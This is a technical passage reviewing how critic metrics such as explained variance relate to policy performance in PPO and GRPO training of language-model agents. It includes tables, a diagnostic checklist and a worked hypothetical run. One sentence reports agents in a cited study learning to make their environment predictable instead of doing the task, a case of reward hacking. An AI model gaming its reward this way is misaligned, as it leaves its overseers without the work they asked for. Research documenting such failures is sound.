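Three further experiments changed the critic's contribution directly. In the first, Pan trained a policy on FrozenLake until it converged, then added random noise to each of the critic's predictions for another 150 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, and the predicted values averaged about 0.5 in magnitude. Performance fell as the noise increased, and the policy collapsed completely at 10.

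Because the noise was independent of the policy's choices and $\lambda$ was 1, it could only make the updates noisier. The result is good evidence that a sufficiently poor critic harms learning, but it doesn't show that the harm begins when EV falls below zero. Independent noise lowers EV by the noise variance divided by the return variance. For a policy that succeeds about 60% of the time, the four noise levels lower EV by roughly 0.4, 4, 40 and 400, so the collapse happened when EV was hundreds below zero.

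For the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake, the second experiment replaced the critic's predictions with the average return while the critic kept training. In the third, the critic trained for 200 steps before the policy began to learn. Both changes made learning faster and steadier than in ordinary PPO with the same random seed.

Early replacement is the cleaner test because it uses no additional rollouts. The warmup took 200 steps, as many as the whole FrozenLake run, so its benefit required considerable extra data. Early replacement on Sokoban also ended about 100 steps before the low-EV phase did, which suggests that keeping the critic's worst errors out of the policy updates was enough to help.

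### Switching the critic on and off

Pan uses the sign of explained variance (EV) to choose the baseline for the policy's advantages during training. The baseline is the critic when EV is positive and the average return otherwise. The critic trains in both cases, so the method needs as much memory as PPO. If the variances were known exactly, this rule would always choose the less noisy baseline.

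Pan compared it with four methods on Sokoban, FrozenLake, WebShop (finding and buying a product in a simulated shop) and competition math. StarPO-S is a version of PPO that discards the rollouts with the least varied rewards. DAPO modifies GRPO, partly by replacing groups in which every response earned the same reward. The table lists each run's best validation success rate, in percent.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Math |
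|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| StarPO-S | 45.5 | 35.9 | 17.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| *EVPO* | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

*EVPO* did best on all four tasks. The comparison with PPO is the most informative because the two runs had the same learning rates and number of steps and differed only in the baseline. On Sokoban, *EVPO*'s success rate was nearly double PPO's.

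The comparison with GRPO is less fair. Pan tuned the learning rates for PPO and reused them for GRPO, which barely improved on the untrained model in Sokoban. GRPO and DAPO also trained for 400 steps there, while *EVPO* trained for 500. On math, *EVPO* leads DAPO by 3.1 percentage points, equivalent to one problem in a test set of 32. The table has one score per method and task, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

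Pan tried switching thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and zero gave the best results on both tasks tested. With positive thresholds, which use the critic less, training began normally but collapsed later. Negative thresholds slowed early learning.

The result agrees with the theorem, but the size of the effect is surprising. A threshold of 0.1 discards the critic only when it would remove at most 10% of the variance, so discarding it should do little harm. At $\lambda=1$, the critic does not change the average update, so that cannot explain a collapse either. Noisy EV estimates or chance differences between runs may account for some of the sensitivity. A control that switched baselines on a fixed schedule, ignoring EV, would show how much of the gain depends on measuring EV.

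Kumar and colleagues report a different threshold for tool use. For both model sizes, CARL overtook ordinary PPO around when EV on held-out rollouts passed 0.60. CARL uses differences between the critic's predictions, which may well require a more accurate critic than a baseline does. But EV and CARL's lead both grew during training, so CARL would have overtaken PPO at some value of EV even if EV had no bearing on the result.

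### Better critic metrics without a better policy

The clearest counterexample, in which EV improved but reward did not, comes from preliminary experiments for T1, the terminal agent. Yang and colleagues trained 27-billion-parameter models with different critic learning rates. When they raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's, EV rose from −39 to 0.11. A critic with a higher learning rate also first reached a positive EV at step 30 instead of step 50. The reward stayed flat in all these runs.

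If these runs used $\lambda=1$, as the production run did, the change reduced the variance of the advantages from 40 times that of the returns to 0.89 times. A reduction that large should have improved the policy if critic noise had been limiting it. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tasks and the reward were the problem. When nearly every attempt at a hard task earns zero, a critic can learn to predict the zeros, but the policy still has almost no successes to learn from. The team therefore turned to rewards for partial progress.

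This is consistent with Pan's noise experiment, because critic errors can harm a policy that has something to learn even if removing them does little for a policy that has nothing to learn.

Yang and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion from T1's production run, whose warmed-up critic never had a negative EV. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, rose to 61.8% at step 70 and 64.0% at step 110, when EV was near its highest. They infer that the largest improvements come only after the critic is well calibrated. But the score had already risen from 49.4% to 56.2% by step 10, almost half of the total gain. Both EV and skill tend to increase with training, so the fact that they later rose together is weak evidence that one caused the other.

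Qi and colleagues found that higher explained variance (EV) accompanied better policy performance in some experiments but not in others. On 40,300 math problems, their recipe had a higher EV than a standard critic recipe throughout training, and the policy also performed better. But their recipe also left out advantage normalization, so the policy's gain can't be attributed to the better critic alone. Showing the critic a grading rubric, or the reference answers on the small problem set, raised EV without a lasting benefit to the policy.

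Changes in the policy can also affect the metric. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) changed how PPO assigns credit across an agent's turns but kept the critic's training target the same. EV was higher on average late in training for both model sizes. The paper suggests that the new policy visited situations whose outcomes were easier to predict, and cautions that EV measured on each policy's own rollouts can't isolate an improvement in the critic.

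Scoring the same rollouts with every critic avoids that problem. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues also tested their nine critic checkpoints on rollouts from the same ten policy checkpoints. EV on these shared rollouts had a 0.98 correlation with within-problem AUC, higher than that of the EV logged during training. EV can therefore be a good measure of a critic when the data are fixed, but a higher EV doesn't imply that a policy trained with that critic will be better.

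### How EV can rise after the policy collapses

In Zhou and colleagues' coding comparison, the HL-Gauss critic approached an explained variance (EV) of 1 only after the policy had collapsed. On search questions, the same method kept a positive EV while the policy's performance declined.

*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. They trained one model to attempt a task, reflect on the attempt, and edit a set of notes for the next attempt. One version used PPO and assigned the next attempt's reward to all these outputs. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, this version's test reward reached 0.66 before its training reward fell below 0.05. On two harder agent benchmarks, its test reward fell to nearly zero. The critic's EV was above 0.95 late in each run.

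Returns can be easier to predict when a policy fails than when it succeeds. A collapsed policy may produce the same kind of bad response almost every time, which removes most of the return noise that limits EV. If a few good responses remain and the critic can recognize them, returns still vary enough for EV to be defined, and nearly all of that variance is predictable.

Suppose a policy starts with the earlier success rates of 90% and 10%, for which the highest EV at the prompt is 0.64. After a collapse, 90% of its responses turn into gibberish within a few tokens and always fail. The other 10% are coherent and succeed 99% of the time, so overall success is 9.9%. The returns have a variance of 0.089 and the average noise is 0.001, so a critic that can recognize gibberish reaches an EV of 0.99 after those few tokens.

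With continuous scores, a critic can also reach high explained variance on a broken policy. The policy might earn the same low score every time it attempts a given problem, with different scores for different problems. The critic can then predict the scores just by memorizing the one for each problem.

A collapse can appear in the log as a very high EV, a strongly negative one or a missing value. EV is undefined if every return becomes zero. If only a handful of successes remain and the critic can't predict them, small errors can make EV strongly negative.

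The way EV was measured may explain part of Kim and colleagues' result. Their ordinary PPO run used $\lambda=0.95$. If the critic in the collapsed runs trained on bootstrapped targets with the same $\lambda$, and EV used those targets, then EV partly compared the critic's predictions with its own predictions. Zhou and colleagues used $\lambda=1$, so this can't explain their result.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a poorly fitted critic doesn't explain the decline in policy performance. A high explained variance (EV) late in the run doesn't establish this, because the critic could have been inaccurate when the decline began and become accurate once the policy was failing predictably. The EV just before and during the decline would be better evidence.

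### Which curve moves first

A warning sign has to change before the outcome it predicts. The published accounts of training curves give little support for this.

| Run | Critic metric | Policy | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, Sokoban | EV near or below zero until about step 150 | Success low and unstable over the same steps | Together |
| Pan, FrozenLake | Critic passes the EV test less often from about step 80 | Training stagnates | Together |
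| Zhou and colleagues, HL-Gauss on coding | EV approaches 1 | Already collapsed | Policy first |
| Zhou and colleagues, HL-Gauss on search | EV stays positive | Performance declines | No warning from the sign of EV |
| Kim and colleagues, PPO with notes | EV above 0.95 late in the run | Reward already near zero | High EV after the fall |
| Yang and colleagues, T1 production | EV highest late in the run | Benchmark jumps at steps 70 and 110 | Together |

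There is even less evidence that the critic's gradient norm predicts policy performance. In Zhou and colleagues' coding run with EasyPPO, the norm declined after warmup while EV and reward rose. That run was healthy, so it doesn't show that the norm rises before an unhealthy run fails. The high gradient norm in Pan's Sokoban run was the policy's, not the critic's.

Training reward is also an imperfect reference point. In T1's production run, it leveled off after about 50 steps, while the benchmark score went on to rise by several points. A critic metric could therefore predict training reward but not the held-out performance that developers care about, or the reverse.

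### Measured warning time and false alarms

Some studies test early warnings, but with signals other than critic metrics. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with GRPO, which has no critic, and rewarded them for predicting what would happen next. Some learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of doing the task. The warning rule required falling entropy (less varied token choices), a prediction score of at least 0.95 and episodes close to the maximum length. Its thresholds came from four collapsed runs and then stayed fixed. The rule warned of three other collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead and raised at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. This is the right kind of test, although three collapses of one type are a small sample.

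*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose turns per episode spiked about 15 steps before its reward fell. It recommends treating 1.5 times the usual number of turns as a warning. That rule would have raised a false alarm for an agent like T1, whose average number of turns doubled while its performance improved.

A larger test suggests that general-purpose alarms for failing runs are hard to build. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) monitored 100 failed and 200 healthy training runs at up to four points each. The failures included reward collapses, sudden growth in KL divergence and jumps in the loss that never recovered. At a threshold that allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, the best monitor, which used boosted decision trees on statistics of the training curves, caught 41% of the failures. Language models given the runs' full context caught between 22% and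 36%. The comparison excludes a simple KL threshold, which would have had an unfair advantage because KL growth defined 38 of the failures.

For the failures it caught, the best monitor had a median lead time of 60% of the training budget. Stopping at the alarm would have saved an average of 20% of the budget per failed run, counting the failures it missed. It would also have lost an average of 17% of the budget per healthy run to false alarms. With twice as many healthy runs as failed ones, automatic stopping would have lost 34 budgets of useful training to save 20 for every 100 failed runs. False alarms would do less harm if they only prompted a developer to look at the run.

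None of these tests establishes a warning time or a false-alarm rate for EV, value loss or the critic's gradient norm. An alarm for negative EV would have missed the HL-Gauss policy's decline on search questions. It would also have sounded for about half of T1's first run, even though the benchmark score had risen from 43.8% to 47.2% by step 30. That gain is only three tasks out of 89 and may be partly chance, but the policy had not collapsed.

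## Diagnosing a run and deciding whether to keep the critic

A poor value loss or explained variance can come from the critic, the rollouts or the logging code. Repairing the critic or replacing it with a group baseline makes sense only if the critic is at fault. The checks below start with the easiest, and later checks depend on earlier ones.

### Six checks in order

1. Look at the spread of the returns and the policy's score on held-out prompts. If nearly all returns are equal, the policy has little to learn from and EV is almost meaningless. If the held-out score is rising steadily, a bad critic reading is not urgent. It also helps to read some rollouts. In one of Yang and colleagues' terminal-agent runs, 98.3% of the agent's attempts to summarize its full history failed because the requested summary length didn't match the context budget. The agent then repeated finished work, and its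 average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. No change to the critic would have fixed this.
2. Check the calculation, because every later check uses these numbers. On one saved batch, the mean squared error should equal $(1-\mathrm{EV})\,\mathrm{Var}(G)+b^2$, where $b$ is the mean prediction minus the mean return. If it doesn't, the metrics use different tokens, returns or predictions. Also count the rollouts that never reached the batch. In one T1 step, the scheduler cancelled the 48 slowest of 561 attempts while the log showed a full batch.
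3. Compare the mean prediction with the mean return. EV ignores a constant error, and the value loss mixes it with noise. It is also one of the easier faults to fix, because the critic only has to move all its predictions in the same direction.
4. Calculate EV against observed returns, on rollouts the critic hasn't trained on, and compare it with the highest attainable EV. A low EV is a critic fault only if a better critic could have a higher one.
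5. Plot the raw advantages by the number of tokens so far and by final length. One EV for the whole batch can hide large errors at early tokens, which can bias the policy toward short responses when its $\lambda$ is below 1.
6. Sample continuations from several points in a few responses. This shows whether the critic's prediction falls where a response goes wrong. It comes last because it can take thousands of extra continuations. It is less urgent if the policy's $\lambda$ is 1, since errors within a response then mostly add noise.

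### Symptoms and first changes

Most symptoms have several possible causes, so the table includes a test to run before changing anything.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that separates it from alternatives | First change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal returns, EV missing or erratic | Prompts too easy or too hard | Success rate per prompt over several responses | New prompts or partial credit |
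| Loss, EV and mean error don't fit together | Logging error | Recompute all three from one saved batch | Correct the metric code |
| EV far below zero from the first step | Untrained critic | Freeze the policy and see whether held-out EV rises as the critic trains | Critic warmup |
| Predictions too low while reward rises | Critic lags behind the policy | Include filtered rollouts and see whether the offset remains | More critic steps per batch |
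| Offset shrinks by equal amounts, high value clip fraction | Value clipping | Restart from a checkpoint with a wider range | No value clipping |
| High EV in the log, low EV against observed returns | Bootstrapped targets | Recompute EV with $\lambda=1$ returns | Monte Carlo targets |
| Early tokens have the most positive advantages | Low values for unfinished responses | Compare mean prediction and mean return at each token count | Value pretraining |
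| Good EV but slow learning at $\lambda<1$ | Flat values within responses | Sample continuations around clear mistakes | $\lambda=1$ for the policy |
| EV swings widely between steps | Noisy prompts dominate the critic's updates | Compare critic gradients on prompts with steady and variable returns | Noise weights |
| EV rises while validation falls | Policy collapse | Read rollouts and score old and new critics on the same ones | An earlier checkpoint |

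Each change is best tested on a copy of the run, started from a saved checkpoint, with everything else the same. In the main run, the policy's own progress can move every metric in the table, which makes it hard to tell what the change did.

### A hypothetical run

This invented run trains on math problems with rewards of 0 and 1. The policy and critic both use $\lambda=1$, and the advantages are not normalized. Half the training problems are easier than the other half. The value loss is the plain mean squared error, and the metrics use the critic's prediction at the prompt, made before it trains on the batch. The numbers leave out sampling noise.

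| Step | Return variance | Value loss | EV | Highest EV | Mean advantage | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.210 | 0.233 | 0.19 | 0.19 | +0.25 | 46% |
| 200 | 0.038 | 0.041 | −0.03 | 0.01 | +0.03 | 51% |
| 300 | 0.250 | 0.170 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 58% |

At step 0, the policy succeeds on 70% of its attempts at the easier problems and 10% of its attempts at the harder ones. After warmup, the critic predicts values of 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. Its EV is close to the maximum and its predictions have no offset on average, so nothing needs to change.

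By step 100, the success rates on the two kinds of problem are 90% and 50%, but the critic predicts 0.65 and 0.25. Both predictions are 0.25 too low, which adds 0.0625 to the value loss. The loss has risen by 45% and EV has fallen by almost half, although the validation score is up 14 points. EV fell only because the two success rates are now closer together. It is still as high as it can be at these rates, because the critic predicts the gap between them exactly. Value clipping can't be causing the low predictions, because the critic takes only one step per batch. The developer adds a second critic step.

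At step 200, the success rates are 98% and 94%, and the critic predicts 0.99 and 0.87. The offset is nearly gone, but EV is negative. The low return variance suggests that the policy has almost nothing left to learn from these problems, so the developer keeps the critic and switches to harder problems. A developer who watched only EV might have removed the critic instead, but a group baseline wouldn't help, because all the rewards would be identical in 73% of groups of eight.

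At step 300, the policy solves 80% of its attempts at the easier half of the new problems and 20% at the harder half. The critic predicts 0.7 for the easier half and 0.3 for the harder half. The value loss is four times as high as at step 200, but the run is healthier. The results at the four checkpoints support keeping the critic, with two steps per batch, and changing the training problems.

The same numbers show how large a group would be needed to replace the critic. Apart from any constant error, the critic leaves advantages with variance $\sigma^2+P_c$, the return noise plus the variance of its own errors. A leave-one-out baseline from $n$ responses leaves $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/(n-1)$. The two are equal when

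$$n=1+\frac{\sigma^2}{P_c}=\frac{1-\mathrm{EV}}{\mathrm{EV}_{\max}-\mathrm{EV}} .$$

At step 300, $\sigma^2=0.16$ and $P_c=0.01$, so the critic removes as much noise as a group of 17 responses while using only one response per problem. Even at step 200, where EV is negative, the critic is as good as a group of about 25. At that step, the average over all problems would have been a better baseline than either, and *EVPO*'s switching rule would have chosen it.

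This estimate is rough because the formula divides by a small difference between two noisy numbers. If the EV at step 300 had been 0.28 instead of 0.32, the equivalent group size would have been 9. The formula also covers only the prediction at the prompt. Later in a response, a good critic can predict better than any group average because it uses what the policy has written so far.

### When groups catch up with a critic

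*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei et al., November 2026) is the broadest comparison of PPO and GRPO. It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and all the rewards are automatic. Within each setting, the two methods started from the same policy and used the same policy objective and batch sizes, but they differed in how they sampled responses and calculated advantages.

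Wei and colleagues used two simulated control tasks with 5, 25 or 200 actions per episode, math problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, and terminal tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 64 turns. They increased the batch size by factors of four and counted a method as ahead if it led by more than twice the standard error. PPO relied most on its critic at $\alpha=0.1$ and least at $\alpha=1.5$. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO led or tied.

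| Setting | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 | Leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | Leads from 256 | Leads from 1,024 | Leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | Leads from 65,536 | Ties from 65,536 | Ties from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 | Leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | Leads from 4,096 | Ties from 16,384 | PPO stays ahead |
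| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Ties from 256 | PPO stays ahead | PPO stays ahead |
| Math | Leads from 1,024 | Ties from 1,024 | Ties from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Ties from 2,048 | Ties from 2,048 |

In their summary, Wei and colleagues report that at the largest batch sizes, GRPO led in 6 of the 7 comparisons with heavy reliance on the critic, but in only 6 of the 16 with lighter reliance. This fits their gradient model, in which larger batches remove noise but not bias.

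Setting the two methods' expected cosines equal, with $c$ for alignment and $\nu$ for noise as before, gives the batch size at which they are equally good:

$$B^*=\frac{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{GRPO}}-c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2-c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2}.$$

With alignments of 0.8 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO, and noise scales of 1,000 and 4,000, the crossover is at about 6,300 rollouts. Doubling both noise scales doubles the crossover, which would explain why longer episodes favor the critic. As episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's measured noise scale rose roughly in proportion, from 13 to 533 on Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah is the more complex task, but it also has different dynamics and rewards, so Wei and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference between the two tasks to complexity.

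On math tasks, the best PPO variant beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. These batch sizes put GRPO at an unusual disadvantage, because the smaller batch contained only two problems with two responses each. On terminal tasks, where the setup was closer to realistic training, both PPO variants beat GRPO at batch sizes of 128 and 512, by up to 5.9 points. At 2,048, all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

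However, Wei and colleagues trained each terminal configuration with only one seed. Their error estimates come from evaluating each trained model eight times, so they don't include the variation between training runs. As in the math runs, the critic also had extra information, here the hidden tests and the target state of each task.

PPO saved the most compute at small budgets. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. Pretraining the critic took another 16,000 attempts, compared with 25,600 in the PPO run itself. If pretraining adds 63% to the compute, the total is about 148 GPU-hours, even when the critic is used for only one run. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. These figures exclude processor time for the agents' sandboxes. That time grows with the number of attempts, so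 including it would favor the method that needs fewer.

### T1's trial of GRPO

Before choosing PPO for T1, Yang and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO, using the same tasks, reward and hardware budget. The training reward fluctuated without a trend. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the GRPO model solved 46 of 89 tasks (51.7%) at both steps 10 and 20. The PPO run scored 56.2% at step 10 and between 55.1% and 57.3% from steps 20 to 60.

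The gap at step 10 is four tasks, and Yang and colleagues regard about three tasks as normal variation between evaluations of the same model. They also scored GRPO at just two early checkpoints, while PPO made its later gains at steps 70 and 110. The PPO run started with a warmed-up critic, which took extra compute that GRPO didn't need. The trial was a reasonable basis for an engineering decision, but it doesn't show how much GRPO would have improved with more training.

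Yang and colleagues give three reasons for GRPO's result. The first is that groups with identical rewards contribute no gradient. Such groups should be less common with T1's partial credit than with a pass/fail reward. Ignoring them also loses less information than it seems. If a policy solves a task 2% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 85% of groups, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. With an accurate critic it would still learn little from them, because each failed attempt would have an advantage of only −0.02 at the prompt.

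The other two reasons are more convincing. With groups of eight, a batch of 512 attempts covers 64 tasks instead of 512. Groups also make slow attempts a bigger problem. T1's scheduler starts 560 attempts and trains on the first 512 to finish, but a group missing its slow attempts no longer gives a fair average for its task.

### Why GLM-5.2 went back to a critic

Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but changed methods for GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* attributes the change to dividing long attempts into pieces. A group baseline compares responses that start from the same prompt, but the second pieces of two attempts start from different histories, so their rewards are not directly comparable. A critic can predict the return from each piece's own starting point.

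Hou and colleagues consider the delay described earlier more important, in which finished attempts go stale while they wait for their group. They compare the methods at a batch size of 128, made up of 16 problems with eight attempts each for GRPO and 128 single attempts for their own method. Both methods in the table ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling. GRPO without this rule collapsed after about 160 steps, so its lower scores are not evidence for the critic.

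| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| Single attempts, masking rule only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 | Not reported |
| Single attempts, full recipe | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

The middle row appears to be a run with a critic but without the improvements to the critic's training. If so, those improvements account for most of the lead over GRPO on three of the four math benchmarks, and an ordinary critic was only slightly better than a group average. The two methods also performed similarly until about step 400, so a short trial would have missed the difference. This is another reason not to rely on T1's comparison at steps 10 and 20.

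The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model, so they don't measure how the change affected the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. However, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also trained its next model on single attempts and on long attempts divided into segments.

### Memory against repeated rollouts

A full-size critic roughly doubles the memory that training needs. T1's critic is a second copy of a 122-billion-parameter model. In Yang and colleagues' memory formula, weights, gradients and optimizer state take 18 bytes per parameter, so one copy of the critic needs about 2.2 terabytes before activations. The team avoided buying more hardware by moving one network out of GPU memory while the other trained. This took some work because the first joint update ran out of memory, although the critic had trained alone without trouble.

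A smaller critic is one way to reduce this overhead. *SPPO* treats the whole response as a single action, so its critic only predicts the return at the prompt, and it can train a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic. SPPO needs only one response per prompt, but like GRPO it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Wei and colleagues didn't vary the size of the critic, so their compute comparison might favor PPO more if a smaller critic worked equally well.

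Group baselines need little extra memory but more attempts per prompt. How much this matters depends on how much compute generation takes, which was about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in Wei and colleagues' terminal runs. Their results favor a critic when attempts are long and compute-intensive and batches are small, and a group baseline when responses are short and there is enough compute for batches of a thousand or more.

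The equivalent group size helps in deciding whether to keep an existing critic. The critic is probably not worth its memory if it still does no better than a group of four after a warmup, Monte Carlo targets and more frequent updates, and the run can easily sample eight responses per prompt. If the tasks allow only one attempt, a group baseline isn't available. The alternative to repairing the critic is then a simpler baseline, such as an average of past rewards, which did much worse than the critic in Hou and colleagues' math runs.

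A direct comparison should start both methods from the same policy and give them equal total compute, including the critic's pretraining. It should run for several hundred steps with more than one seed and allow each method its own batch size, since Wei and colleagues found that the best method depends on batch size.

None of these comparisons used a reward model trained on human preferences. In ordinary RLHF, responses are short, so repeated sampling takes little compute, and groups rarely have identical rewards because the scores are continuous. Both facts favor a group baseline. But GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is riskier with continuous scores. If eight responses to a prompt score between 2.00 and 2.01, the division turns trivial differences into advantages as large as those from a group with scores between −3 and 3. For this reason, Wei and colleagues mainly used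 GRPO without the division in their control tasks, which had continuous rewards.
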